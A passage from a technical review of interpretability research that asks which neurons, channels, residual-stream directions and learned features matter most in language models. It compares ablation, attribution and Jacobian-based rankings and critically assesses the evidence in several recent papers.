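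The same method can trace which earlier neurons a given neuron depends on. Each link's score is the earlier neuron's activation times the derivative of the later neuron's activation with respect to it. Arora and colleagues scored up to 500,000 links between the top 1,000 neurons and found that keeping around 100,000 of the strongest preserved more than 80 percent of the behaviour. (The paper gives this as 10 percent of the candidates, but with at most 500,000 candidates it must be at least 20 percent.) Each neuron keeps about 100 incoming links on average, so the dependencies are much less sparse than the list of neurons.

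Scoring direct links worked better than scoring total effects, which include routes through other MLP neurons. One likely reason is that a total effect counts the same route several times, once for each pair of neurons along it.

### Do the same neurons matter on every prompt?

Verb agreement in fixed templates is an easy case, because every prompt poses nearly the same problem. Li and Subramani used six more varied tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, finding the right name in a sentence about two people, reading an object's colour from a passage, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions called ARC. Alongside necessity, they asked for two further properties:

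- Consistency: the same neurons should rank high on different examples of a task.
- Specificity: removing a task's neurons should harm that task more than removing another task's neurons does.

They ranked the neurons separately on each of 1,000 examples and kept the top 10 percent. A task's list consists of the neurons that were in the top 10 percent on at least half of its examples. To measure consistency, they calculated what share of an average example's top 10 percent was on the task's list. The median was 3.9 percent with integrated gradients and 4.5 percent with RelP. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the figures were 88.6 and 78.4 percent.

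The cutoff partly explains the low figures for neurons. The top 10 percent contains at least 22,900 neurons, most of which probably have small, noisy scores. But stricter cutoffs do not always help. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 1 percent for any one of the harder ARC questions is about 2,400 neurons, but only 37 neurons are in the top 1 percent on at least half of those questions.

The neurons that do recur are often necessary. Li and Subramani define necessity as

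(accuracy without random neurons − accuracy without the task's neurons) / accuracy of the intact model

where both groups have the same size. The average was 0.49 for integrated gradients and 0.50 for RelP, so removing a task's list cost about half of the model's accuracy on top of the damage from removing random neurons.

The name task is an exception, since removing the neurons that recur across its examples left accuracy at 100 percent. An experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 recurring features also had no effect, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name at least 100,000 times less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from example to example. A ranking averaged over many prompts can therefore favour the template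 features and miss the ones that select the name.

These necessity results do not depend much on the replacement value. When Li and Subramani used mean instead of zero ablation, the accuracy losses had a correlation of 0.86 with the original ones for lists from integrated gradients, and 0.80 for lists from RelP. For necessity itself, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.94. Li and Janson found much weaker agreement between rankings by zero ablation and by other methods, but they used each ablation method to build a ranking, whereas Li and Subramani kept the lists the same and changed only the test. Their agreement therefore shows that the damage from removing a given group is robust, but not whether the order of the neurons within it is.

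The choice of scoring method matters more. The lists that integrated gradients and RelP produced for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.16. That is far above chance, since random lists of a few thousand neurons would hardly overlap, but most of the neurons on one list were still missing from the other. Removing the neurons on either list did about the same damage, so neither can be treated as the definitive list of neurons that matter for the task.

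### When removing one task's neurons harms another

If removing the top-ranked neurons for addition also ruins a model's answers to science questions, the ranking does not explain how the model adds. The neurons may be part of a mechanism that both tasks use, or the model may need them for every task. Testing only addition cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Li and Subramani measured this with a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task lost when they removed its own neurons minus the average it lost when they removed another task's. For neurons, the gap was 29.4 percentage points with integrated gradients and 26.8 with RelP. For heads and MLP blocks it was only 0.7 and 5.4, so removing the components ranked important for one task hurt other tasks nearly as much.

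Neuron lists are fairly specific to their tasks, but removing the listed neurons also lowers accuracy on other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, addition lost all of its accuracy when its own neurons were removed, and the colour task and the two ARC tasks each lost between 55 and 72 percent of theirs. These four tasks still lost between 26 and 31 percent of their accuracy when another task's neurons were removed.

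The size of the lists probably explains some of this. In the same model, the list for the colour task has almost 6,900 neurons, while the list for the harder ARC questions has about 170. Removing thousands of neurons can do general damage whatever their roles, and the comparison between tasks does not correct for this. The result on the harder ARC questions is more convincing than the average gap suggests, because removing so few neurons cut accuracy by more than half.

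Alternatively, a few neurons might appear on most lists and cause the damage on every task. Apart from those for the two ARC tasks, the lists barely overlap, but even a small overlap can include dozens of neurons. Li and Subramani removed the shared components separately only for heads and blocks, where this did more damage than removing the unshared ones on every task except addition. No one has yet run this experiment on neurons.

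The ranking also depends on how the prompts are altered. For the ARC questions, the altered prompt lists the same answer options in a different order. A neuron that recalls the relevant science should behave much the same in both versions, so a − a′ is small and the neuron scores low. The method mainly finds neurons that pick the letter of the answer. The ranking is reasonable for that step, but it isn't a list of the model's science neurons.

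### Neurons that every task needs

A ranking based on differences between prompts will also miss a neuron that is always strongly active. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for such units. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a problem in another language, and recorded the average size of every activation while the model answered. They kept the units that ranked near the top of their block on all four prompts. They then removed more and more of these, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model stopped working.

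The researchers call the channels they identified keystone neurons, but they define a neuron more broadly than usual, as any row or column of the weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks. Many of these channels apply no nonlinear function. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,245,184 of them. Removing 90 from the version trained to follow instructions brought its score to zero on all four benchmarks. When the researchers chose channels at random, they had to remove about 144,000 to get the same result.

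They also removed the channels with the largest weight norms, in equal number. These are the accuracies in percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MATH500, a set of competition problems:

| Channels removed | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| Random | 70.6 | 48.6 | 74.5 | 68.8 |
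| Largest weight norm | 67.6 | 29.5 | 45.2 | 10.8 |
| Keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is one of the few direct tests of a connectivity-based ranking in large language models. Ranking channels by weight norm clearly did better than chance, especially in Qwen2.5, but ranking them by activity found far more damaging channels.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to weight norm, because Ji and colleagues chose the number of keystone channels by looking for the point where the model collapses, so the collapse itself is no surprise. They discovered how few channels it takes, and that mostly the same ones turn up whichever prompts they use. Across five separate sets of prompts, the resulting lists overlapped by 74 to 97 percent on average, depending on the model.

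Replacing the activations of the keystone channels with their mean over a response, instead of zero, also brought every score to zero. Rescaling the channels hurt performance too, though it did not always destroy it completely. In two Qwen2.5 models, increasing or reducing the channels' output sharply lowered the average score, while random channels could be rescaled over a much wider range without this effect.

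These results identify units that the model needs to work at all, rather than units that drive any one behaviour. The MMLU scores of zero are a strong sign of this, because a model that had lost its knowledge but could still choose among four options would score about 25 percent by guessing. A score of zero means the model no longer gives usable answers.

Even so, the removal does not damage every ability in every model. In Qwen3 8B, all four benchmark scores were zero after the removal, but perplexity on ordinary web text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity rose from 12 to nearly 19,000. Qwen3 8B could still predict most text fairly well, so its failure on the benchmarks must have more to do with generating whole answers, where one bad token can spoil all the tokens after it.

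Ji and colleagues suggest using the list to choose which channels to train. They trained two Llama models on mathematics problems and updated only the keystone channels. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 29.3 to 50.3 percent in the 1B model, compared with 45.0 percent when they updated all the weights. In the 8B model it rose from 83.4 to 84.3 percent, while updating all the weights lowered it to 70.1 percent. But both methods used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for updating the whole 8B model. Training an equally small set of random channels would show whether the gains come from the keystone channels in particular or from updating so few weights.

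### Neurons that appear in every copy of a model

Another way to look for important neurons is to train the same model several times and see which neurons reappear. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, did this with five copies of GPT-2 Small, each trained from scratch. They matched each neuron in one copy to the neuron in another copy whose activity correlated with it most over 5 million tokens of text. They then subtracted a baseline from that correlation. The baseline was the highest correlation they found after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons together, which is the similarity to expect if individual neurons had no special status. A neuron counted as universal if the difference was above 0.5.

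About 5 percent of neurons counted as universal a quarter of the way through training, and nearly 6 percent did after three quarters. Most of them stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next, particularly in the last layers.

Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing non-universal ones had little effect. The paper describes the second group as all the non-universal neurons, which would mean that GPT-2 hardly uses 94 percent of its MLP neurons. That is hard to believe. The result is more plausible if the second group was a sample the same size as the first, but the paper does not make this clear, so the strength of the evidence is uncertain.

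Removing the first layer's universal neurons did far more damage than removing those of any later layer. Everything later in the network depends on the first layer, so some of the overall effect may come from these neurons' position rather than their universality. But when Nandan and colleagues compared the two groups within each layer, removing the universal neurons still did more damage.

Loss and the change in output probabilities, both measured on general text, cannot show which behaviours suffer. Universality is therefore evidence of broad importance at best. It may also be useful because a neuron that reappears in every copy of the model is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

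### Does a clear meaning make a neuron important?

Unlike changing a keystone channel, changing the activity of a neuron that drives one behaviour should lead the model to a different but sensible answer. Arora and colleagues found such a neuron in layer 23 of the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. It responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. They asked the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require it to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions by multiplying the neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2.

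For the Dallas question, their method found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions made sense for the task and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

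The exception was the group of six neurons for the concept of a state. They had high scores and clear descriptions, one of them "statehood", but no factor the researchers report changed the model's top answer. Most of the other high-scoring neurons had no description useful enough to include. Choosing neurons by how clear their meaning is would have kept this group, which didn't change the answer, and discarded more than 200 neurons that ranked as important.

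Sparse autoencoder features did not give a better ranking than neurons in Li and Subramani's experiments, although they are meant to have clearer meanings. In Gemma 2 2B, feature lists were about as necessary and specific as neuron lists. The feature lists were more consistent on average (17.3 percent against 9.4 percent), mostly because of addition.

The feature lists were also about ten times shorter, but much of that difference comes from the selection rule, so it does not necessarily contradict the finding that neurons are just as sparse. The researchers took the top 10 percent of all neurons, but only the top 10 percent of the features whose activity differed between the two prompts, which is a far smaller pool. A fair comparison of size would require finding the shortest list of neurons that does the same damage, which they did not do.

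## Do transformer residual streams have a similar structure?

A transformer's MLP neurons affect later layers only through the residual stream. If a few places in the stream carried most of that influence, as some units do in a recurrent network, researchers could study those places instead of scoring hundreds of thousands of neurons.

A transformer's residual stream could have a similar structure in several ways, any of which could hold without the others. It might have hub units, or communities of units that are active together. A few units or directions might have most of the influence on the output. The wiring might also predict which ones these are, as it does in a linear recurrent network.

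The answer also depends on what counts as the wiring, because a transformer has no single wiring diagram. *A Path Already Walked*, a position paper on borrowing methods from network neuroscience, lists the choices researchers must make. A node can be a coordinate, neuron, attention head or learned feature, and a link can be a weight, a correlation, a derivative or the measured effect of an intervention. The choice of prompts and of random networks for comparison matters too. Published studies make different choices, so a hub in one may be an ordinary node in another.

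### Depth as time

A transformer layer adds something to the stream:

h(k+1) = h(k) + fₖ(h(k))

Here k is the number of the layer and fₖ stands for its attention heads and MLP block together. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, treat k as time. Each layer then has a Jacobian Jₖ, which is the identity matrix plus the derivative of fₖ. A small disturbance that enters at the first of 32 layers reaches the end multiplied by

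P = J₃₁ J₃₀ … J₁ J₀

This is the same product as in a recurrent network, except that each transformer layer has its own weights. The leading eigenvectors of any one matrix therefore can't show which units matter in the long run, and a unit with a lot of influence in layer 5 may have little in layer 20. The product also follows only one token position, whereas attention carries influence between positions.

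### A ranking of coordinates depends on the basis

Residual units have another problem that neurons do not, because the weights can undo a rotation of the stream. If a rotation Q turns every vector h into Qh, the matrices that write to the stream change from W₂ to QW₂, and the matrices that read from it change from W₁ to W₁Qᵀ. A neuron then receives

(W₁Qᵀ)(Qh) = W₁h

exactly as before. The token embeddings and the unembedding matrix change in the same way, and the model gives the same output on every prompt.

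This works only if the normalisation steps are compatible with the rotation. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, divides the stream by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation doesn't change. It then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, so one has to move these gains into the next weight matrix before rotating. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The rotation must keep this direction unchanged, or one must build the subtraction into the weights. Some models also normalise a block's output just before adding it to the stream. No weight matrix comes between those gains and the stream, so an arbitrary rotation is possible only if the gains are all equal.

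Where the rotation is possible, it can change any ranking of coordinates. Suppose the output depends on a two-dimensional stream through 3h₁ + 4h₂, so the coordinates have influences of 3 and 4. Rotating the first axis to point along (3, 4) changes the influences to 5 and 0, even though the model is the same. By contrast, the singular values of a Jacobian do not change under rotation, so a claim about how many directions carry influence does not depend on the choice of axes.

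### Training makes some coordinates unusual

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Caples and Neuhaus explain that the scale of activations varies widely between the coordinates of a trained model, and that some are large enough for researchers to call them outlier channels. If every basis were equally natural, the coordinates should all look roughly alike. Researchers at Anthropic had ruled out several causes and were left with the hypothesis that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, produces the outlier channels.

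Adam is a plausible cause because it treats coordinates separately, dividing each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. If a model were rotated before training, plain gradient descent would produce a rotated version of the same trained model, but Adam would produce a different one. The axes therefore matter during training with Adam, even if the architecture does not distinguish them.

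An unusual scale does not show that a coordinate is important, since later layers may not use it. But a very large coordinate can have an effect even if no later weights use it, because it changes the normalisation divisor. Entropy neurons work in a similar way.

High correlations between a unit's activations in successive layers do not by themselves show that the residual stream has special coordinates. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) measured these correlations in Llama 3.1 8B across 1,000 texts. Most were high, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, which Fernando and Guitchounts found surprising for a stream without a preferred basis. But each layer adds its update to the unit's current value, and this alone produces high correlations. If the update is unrelated to the current value and has a quarter of its variance, the correlation is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. The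 same would be true after a rotation, so repeating the measurement in randomly rotated coordinates would show whether the original ones are special.

### A few directions carry most of the influence

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, fed each vector into a separate copy of the layer and took the derivative of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. For OLMo, they also did this on the untrained model and on a checkpoint about a third of the way through training. The untrained model has the same architecture as the final one, so any difference between them must come from training.

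They measured how non-normal each layer is by comparing the 64 input directions it amplifies most with the 64 directions in which its strongest outputs come out. This self-alignment is 1 for a symmetric matrix. It is about 0.016 if the two sets of directions are unrelated, in a stream with 4,096 coordinates. The last column gives the effective rank of the product of all layers:

| Model | Self-alignment, early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Effective rank over full depth |
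|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 326 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 | about 42 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 5.9 |

In the early layers of the trained models, especially Llama and Gemma, the inputs that produce the largest responses point in different directions from those responses. The late layers are closer to symmetric, but mainly because they add less to the stream relative to what they pass on unchanged. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the identity matrix from each Jacobian in Llama, leaving only what the layer adds, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth, so the layers' own computation is non-normal throughout.

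They also describe the early layers as dominated by rotation, and report that about 98 percent of the eigenvalues in every model come in complex pairs, which combine rotation with growth or shrinkage. About 99 percent of the eigenvalues would be complex in a matrix of this size filled with independent random numbers, so the reported percentage is not distinctive.

Effective rank measures more directly whether influence passes through a few channels. Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436, but the product of all 32 layers has an effective rank of only 6.7. A small random disturbance at the start would therefore survive mostly as a combination of about seven patterns at the end. In OLMo, the full product's effective rank fell from 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so training produced most of the narrowing. This is about an eightfold fall, although the paper describes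 it as two orders of magnitude. The real fall may be larger, because the calculation kept at most 512 directions while multiplying the layers, which limits the untrained value far more than the trained ones.

Each layer's strongest outputs align poorly with the next layer's most sensitive inputs. Their overlap was at chance level in Llama and about twice chance in trained OLMo. A direction that one layer amplifies strongly may therefore have little effect on the next, so a ranking from a single layer may not reflect influence across the whole model.

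Fernando and Guitchounts then asked whether the narrowing comes from the eigenvalues or from the non-normal part of each layer. They wrote each average Jacobian as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

where Q here is a complex change of basis that preserves lengths, Λ contains the eigenvalues and N passes signals one way from some patterns to others. A normal matrix has N = 0. Setting N to zero in every layer raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4 in Llama and from 55.5 to 314 in OLMo. (The starting values differ slightly from those in the table, and the paper does not explain why.) Replacing N with random numbers of the same total size raised it even more, to 216 and 349. So the narrowing depends on the particular pattern that training gives N, not just on its size. Still, without N, Llama's effective rank was only 45 in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the non-normal part is not the whole explanation.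 These changes affected only the linear approximation, not the running model, so they say nothing about how its text would change.

Weak directions can still carry information when the effective rank is low, as they did in Hawes and Nolan's track-running network. The measure uses squared singular values, so the largest count most. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and nine of 1 has an effective rank of about 1.6, although it transmits all ten directions. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore overstate the bottleneck when they treat it as an upper limit on how many independent features can travel from the input to the output in one pass. The derivatives also describe only small changes.

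Even a very narrow bottleneck would not create hubs in the residual stream. Suppose that only one direction gets through, with an entry of 1/64 in each of its 4,096 coordinates. Every residual unit then has exactly the same influence, so ranking the units would be pointless.

### Do units that bridge communities have more influence?

To look for structure among the units themselves, Fernando and Guitchounts linked each residual unit to the 20 others whose activations correlated most strongly with its own, positively or negatively, over the 1,000 passages. They then used an algorithm to divide the units into communities densely connected by positive links. Every layer had between 6 and 87 communities.

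Averaging the Jacobian over these communities preserved more of its structure than averaging over random groups of the same sizes. But this was also true in all 32 layers of untrained OLMo, where the effect was larger than in any trained model. Such communities therefore arise partly from the architecture, and their existence is not evidence that the model has learned to divide computation among groups of units.

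A unit's position among the communities is a different matter. The participation coefficient measures how evenly its links spread over them:

pᵢ = 1 − Σ (kᵢ꜀ / kᵢ)²

Here kᵢ꜀ is the total strength of unit i's links to community c, kᵢ is the total strength of all its links, and the sum runs over communities. High-scoring units bridge communities. A unit scores 0 if all its links go to one community, and 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75 if they are spread evenly over four.

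Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 10% of units with the highest participation to the 10% with the lowest. For each unit, they computed the length of its column in the Jacobian, which measures how strongly the layer responds to a small change in that unit. They expressed the difference between the groups as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

In untrained OLMo, the groups did not differ significantly in influence in any layer. A third of the way through training, bridging units had significantly more influence in 14 of the 32 layers, with a median d of 0.124 over all layers. By the end of training, they had significantly more influence in 24 layers, and the median d was 0.248. In Llama, bridging units had significantly more influence in 16 of 32 layers. In Gemma, they had significantly less influence in 13 of 42 layers and significantly more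 in 4.

Whether bridging units had more influence or less varied with how symmetric the layer was. They tended to have less influence in layers with a self-alignment below about 0.1 and more in layers above about 0.5. This accounts for Gemma's reversed results, because many of its layers are strongly non-normal. It also means that the rule "units that bridge communities matter more" can't be right for every model, or even every layer.

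The effect is small, so participation would be a poor way to rank individual units even where the relationship is statistically clear. If column lengths were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a d of 0.248 would mean that a random high-participation unit has more influence than a random low-participation one about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The comparison also leaves out the 80 percent of units between the two groups.

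The number of significant layers is not robust either. When Fernando and Guitchounts repeated the analysis with three other ways of finding communities, the 24 significant layers in trained OLMo became 4, 8 and 12, and the 16 in Llama became 15, 1 and 3. They take it as support that the methods agree on the direction of the effect, and acknowledge that its size depends on the method.

The experiment provides limited evidence about wiring and behaviour. It links units by correlations in their activity rather than by weights, so it does not test a connectivity-based ranking. Each Jacobian also comes from a layer given only one token. An attention head must then give that token all of its attention, so the derivative misses any effect on which other tokens the head would attend to. A long column shows only that a unit has a large effect on the next layer. Later layers may cancel that effect,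 and the experiment did not test whether ablating the units made the model's predictions worse.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, also built correlation graphs. The nodes, which they call neurons, are residual units, meaning coordinates of the hidden state between layers. A small trained network could use the correlations within a single passage of text to estimate how well the model predicted that passage. In GPT-2, it explained 91 percent of the variance in perplexity using correlations and about 39 percent using activations. Part of this advantage may come from the larger input, since a graph of 768 units has about 590,000 entries.

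Prediction alone does not show that the model uses the correlations, because a difficult passage may change both the pattern of activity and the perplexity. Zheng and colleagues therefore looked for hubs that recur across questions in the MMLU knowledge test and intervened on the top 1 percent of units in five Qwen2.5 models. They regard the results as causal evidence that the models use this structure. Such a test would support ranking units by their correlations only if intervening on the hubs did more damage than intervening on other units with equally large activations. Otherwise, the damage might come from disturbing outlier channels.

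### Disturbing the stream

Researchers can intervene on the residual stream along directions other than its individual coordinates. In their 2025 paper, Fernando and Guitchounts found the two directions in which the stream of Llama 3.1 8B varies most over texts and layers. While the model processed one short prompt, they replaced the stream's state with a point on a grid in the plane of these two directions and tracked how the state moved from there.

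When the researchers moved the state at layer 7, 15 or 23, it tended to return towards the normal path. When they moved it at layer 0, it often ended far away. It recovered even less at layer 31, but that is the last layer, so hardly any computation remained to correct the error. The researchers compare this pattern to an attractor, a state to which a system returns after a disturbance. They moved the state by replacing it, which also erased whatever it contained outside the two directions. This is a much larger change than shifting it within the plane. They tested only one prompt in one model, so we don't know how general the recovery is.

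Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, intervened on larger subspaces in ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. He started from the prediction direction, which is the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to choose. After removing it from the stream, he used principal component analysis to divide what was left into three parts:

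- D contains the directions in which the stream varies most between prompts.
- S contains the directions that vary most once D is gone.
- F is everything else, which amounts to thousands of dimensions.

A single disturbance early in the network had the largest effect when applied to F. Scrambling the directions in F while keeping their overall size changed the next-token probabilities by an average KL divergence of 2.8, compared with 0.052 for rotating D. But F is almost the whole stream, so its larger total effect does not make it a set of hubs. D typically had about four effective dimensions in this test, and its effect per dimension was larger than F's.

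The disturbance rotated D by about 102 degrees, but in the seven models that do not use a mixture of experts, D had also recovered to within 2 degrees of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. Guda interprets this as repair by later layers. Some of it could be dilution, since later layers keep adding to the stream, which reduces the early disturbance's share of the total.

To limit the recovery, Guda next rotated the chosen subspace at about 70 percent of the model's depth, at every step of generation. Rotating 12 directions in D now changed the first token on 64 percent of prompts, while rotating 16 directions in S changed it on 28 percent. The kind of response also changed, for example from continuing a story to commenting on it, in 42 percent of the classified outputs for D, 9 percent for S and 1.5 percent for 12 random directions. The random directions are an incomplete control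 because they normally contain much less of the stream's variation than D does, so rotating them moves the state less.

Guda then rotated two sets of directions within F. Rotating the 33 to 51 directions that varied most between prompts gave results much like those for S, and only 9 percent of outputs became incoherent. Rotating the directions that varied most from one generated token to the next, usually 64 of them, made 92 percent of outputs incoherent. Both sets rank high by variance, but choosing directions by their variation between prompts did not find the ones on which generation depends most.

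These subspaces are closer to the low-rank structure of recurrent networks than to hubs, because a few dozen directions can be critical while each spreads over thousands of coordinates. Guda also notes that the case for the prediction direction as an organising axis is incomplete, since the study does not establish whether starting from the second most likely token, or from a random direction, would produce the same ordering.

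### Hubs among learned features

Researchers who think that coordinates are the wrong units can look for hubs among learned features instead. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate an MLP block. They extracted 16,384 features per MLP layer from two Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They then ran a million tokens of web text through the models and linked features in the same layer that were active together.

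Both networks had communities, hubs and short paths between features, much like networks measured in the cortex. Deng and Jin also report a dissociation between structure and function, as in cortical networks, where the physical connections do not match the pattern of joint activity. This mismatch is a reason not to use either as a substitute for the other. A hub in a network of joint activity is a feature that is often active alongside many others. It may cause their activity, respond to the same words or be active very often, and only an intervention can distinguish these cases.

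*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* describes such interventions in Geneformer, the model of gene activity whose paired features overlapped in their effects. The experiment removed each of 4,065 sparse autoencoder features in one layer and recorded which features in three later layers changed substantially. Each change counted as a link, so a hub here is by definition a feature with many effects. The average feature had 343 links, and the most connected one had 2,138.

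The paper calls this distribution heavy-tailed and suggests that the hubs are bottlenecks through which information must flow, but its data support a milder conclusion. The 72 features with more than 1,000 links make up 1.8 percent of all features, and the published counts imply that they have only about 6 to 7 percent of the links. That is several times their share of the features, but more than 90 percent of the measured effects come from other features.

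The paper also suggests that the model may be fragile to the removal of its hubs, but it does not test this, and its other results give a reason for doubt. Removing three related features together had only about 0.59 times the sum of their separate effects, a lower ratio than for pairs, and once two were gone, removing the third usually changed little. If the hubs overlap in the same way, removing all 72 could do much less damage than we would expect from their link counts. Eight of the top 20 hubs had no known biological meaning, so a search limited to clearly labeled features would have missed them.

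### Removing a whole stream

Some newer transformers, called hyper-connected models, have several parallel residual streams. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and writes its output back to all of them in different proportions. Another matrix mixes the streams. Ranking whole streams avoids the rotation problem, because rotating the coordinates inside a stream does not change the effect of setting the entire stream to zero.

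Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model of this kind with 781 million parameters and four streams, numbered 0 to 3. At one layer at a time, they set two streams to zero and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. They then restored one of the two and calculated

recovery = 1 − (divergence with one stream missing) / (divergence with both missing)

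The results are averages over layers. For streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 recovered 81 percent and restoring stream 2 recovered 75 percent. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 recovered 82 percent, but restoring stream 1 recovered only 67 percent. Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, while stream 3 contributes more than stream 1. They also found that streams with very similar representations could differ in how much they recovered, so similarity did not show that one stream could replace another.

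The same figures also show the damage from single ablations, because restoring one of two removed streams leaves only the other removed. Removing stream 0 alone did 25 percent of the damage of removing streams 0 and 2 together, and removing stream 2 alone did 19 percent. These separate effects add up to about 44 percent of the joint damage, compared with between 51 and 62 percent for the other five pairs.

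The choice of measure could produce much of this apparent redundancy. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Suppose two streams push the logits equally far in the same direction and neither compensates for the other. Removing both changes the logits twice as much as removing one and quadruples the divergence, so restoring either stream recovers 75 percent of it, close to what Peng and colleagues found for streams 0 and 2. Removing a whole stream may be too large a change for this approximation to be accurate. Measuring the change in the logits directly would help to show whether the streams compensate for one another, because independent contributions add up before the final normalisation.
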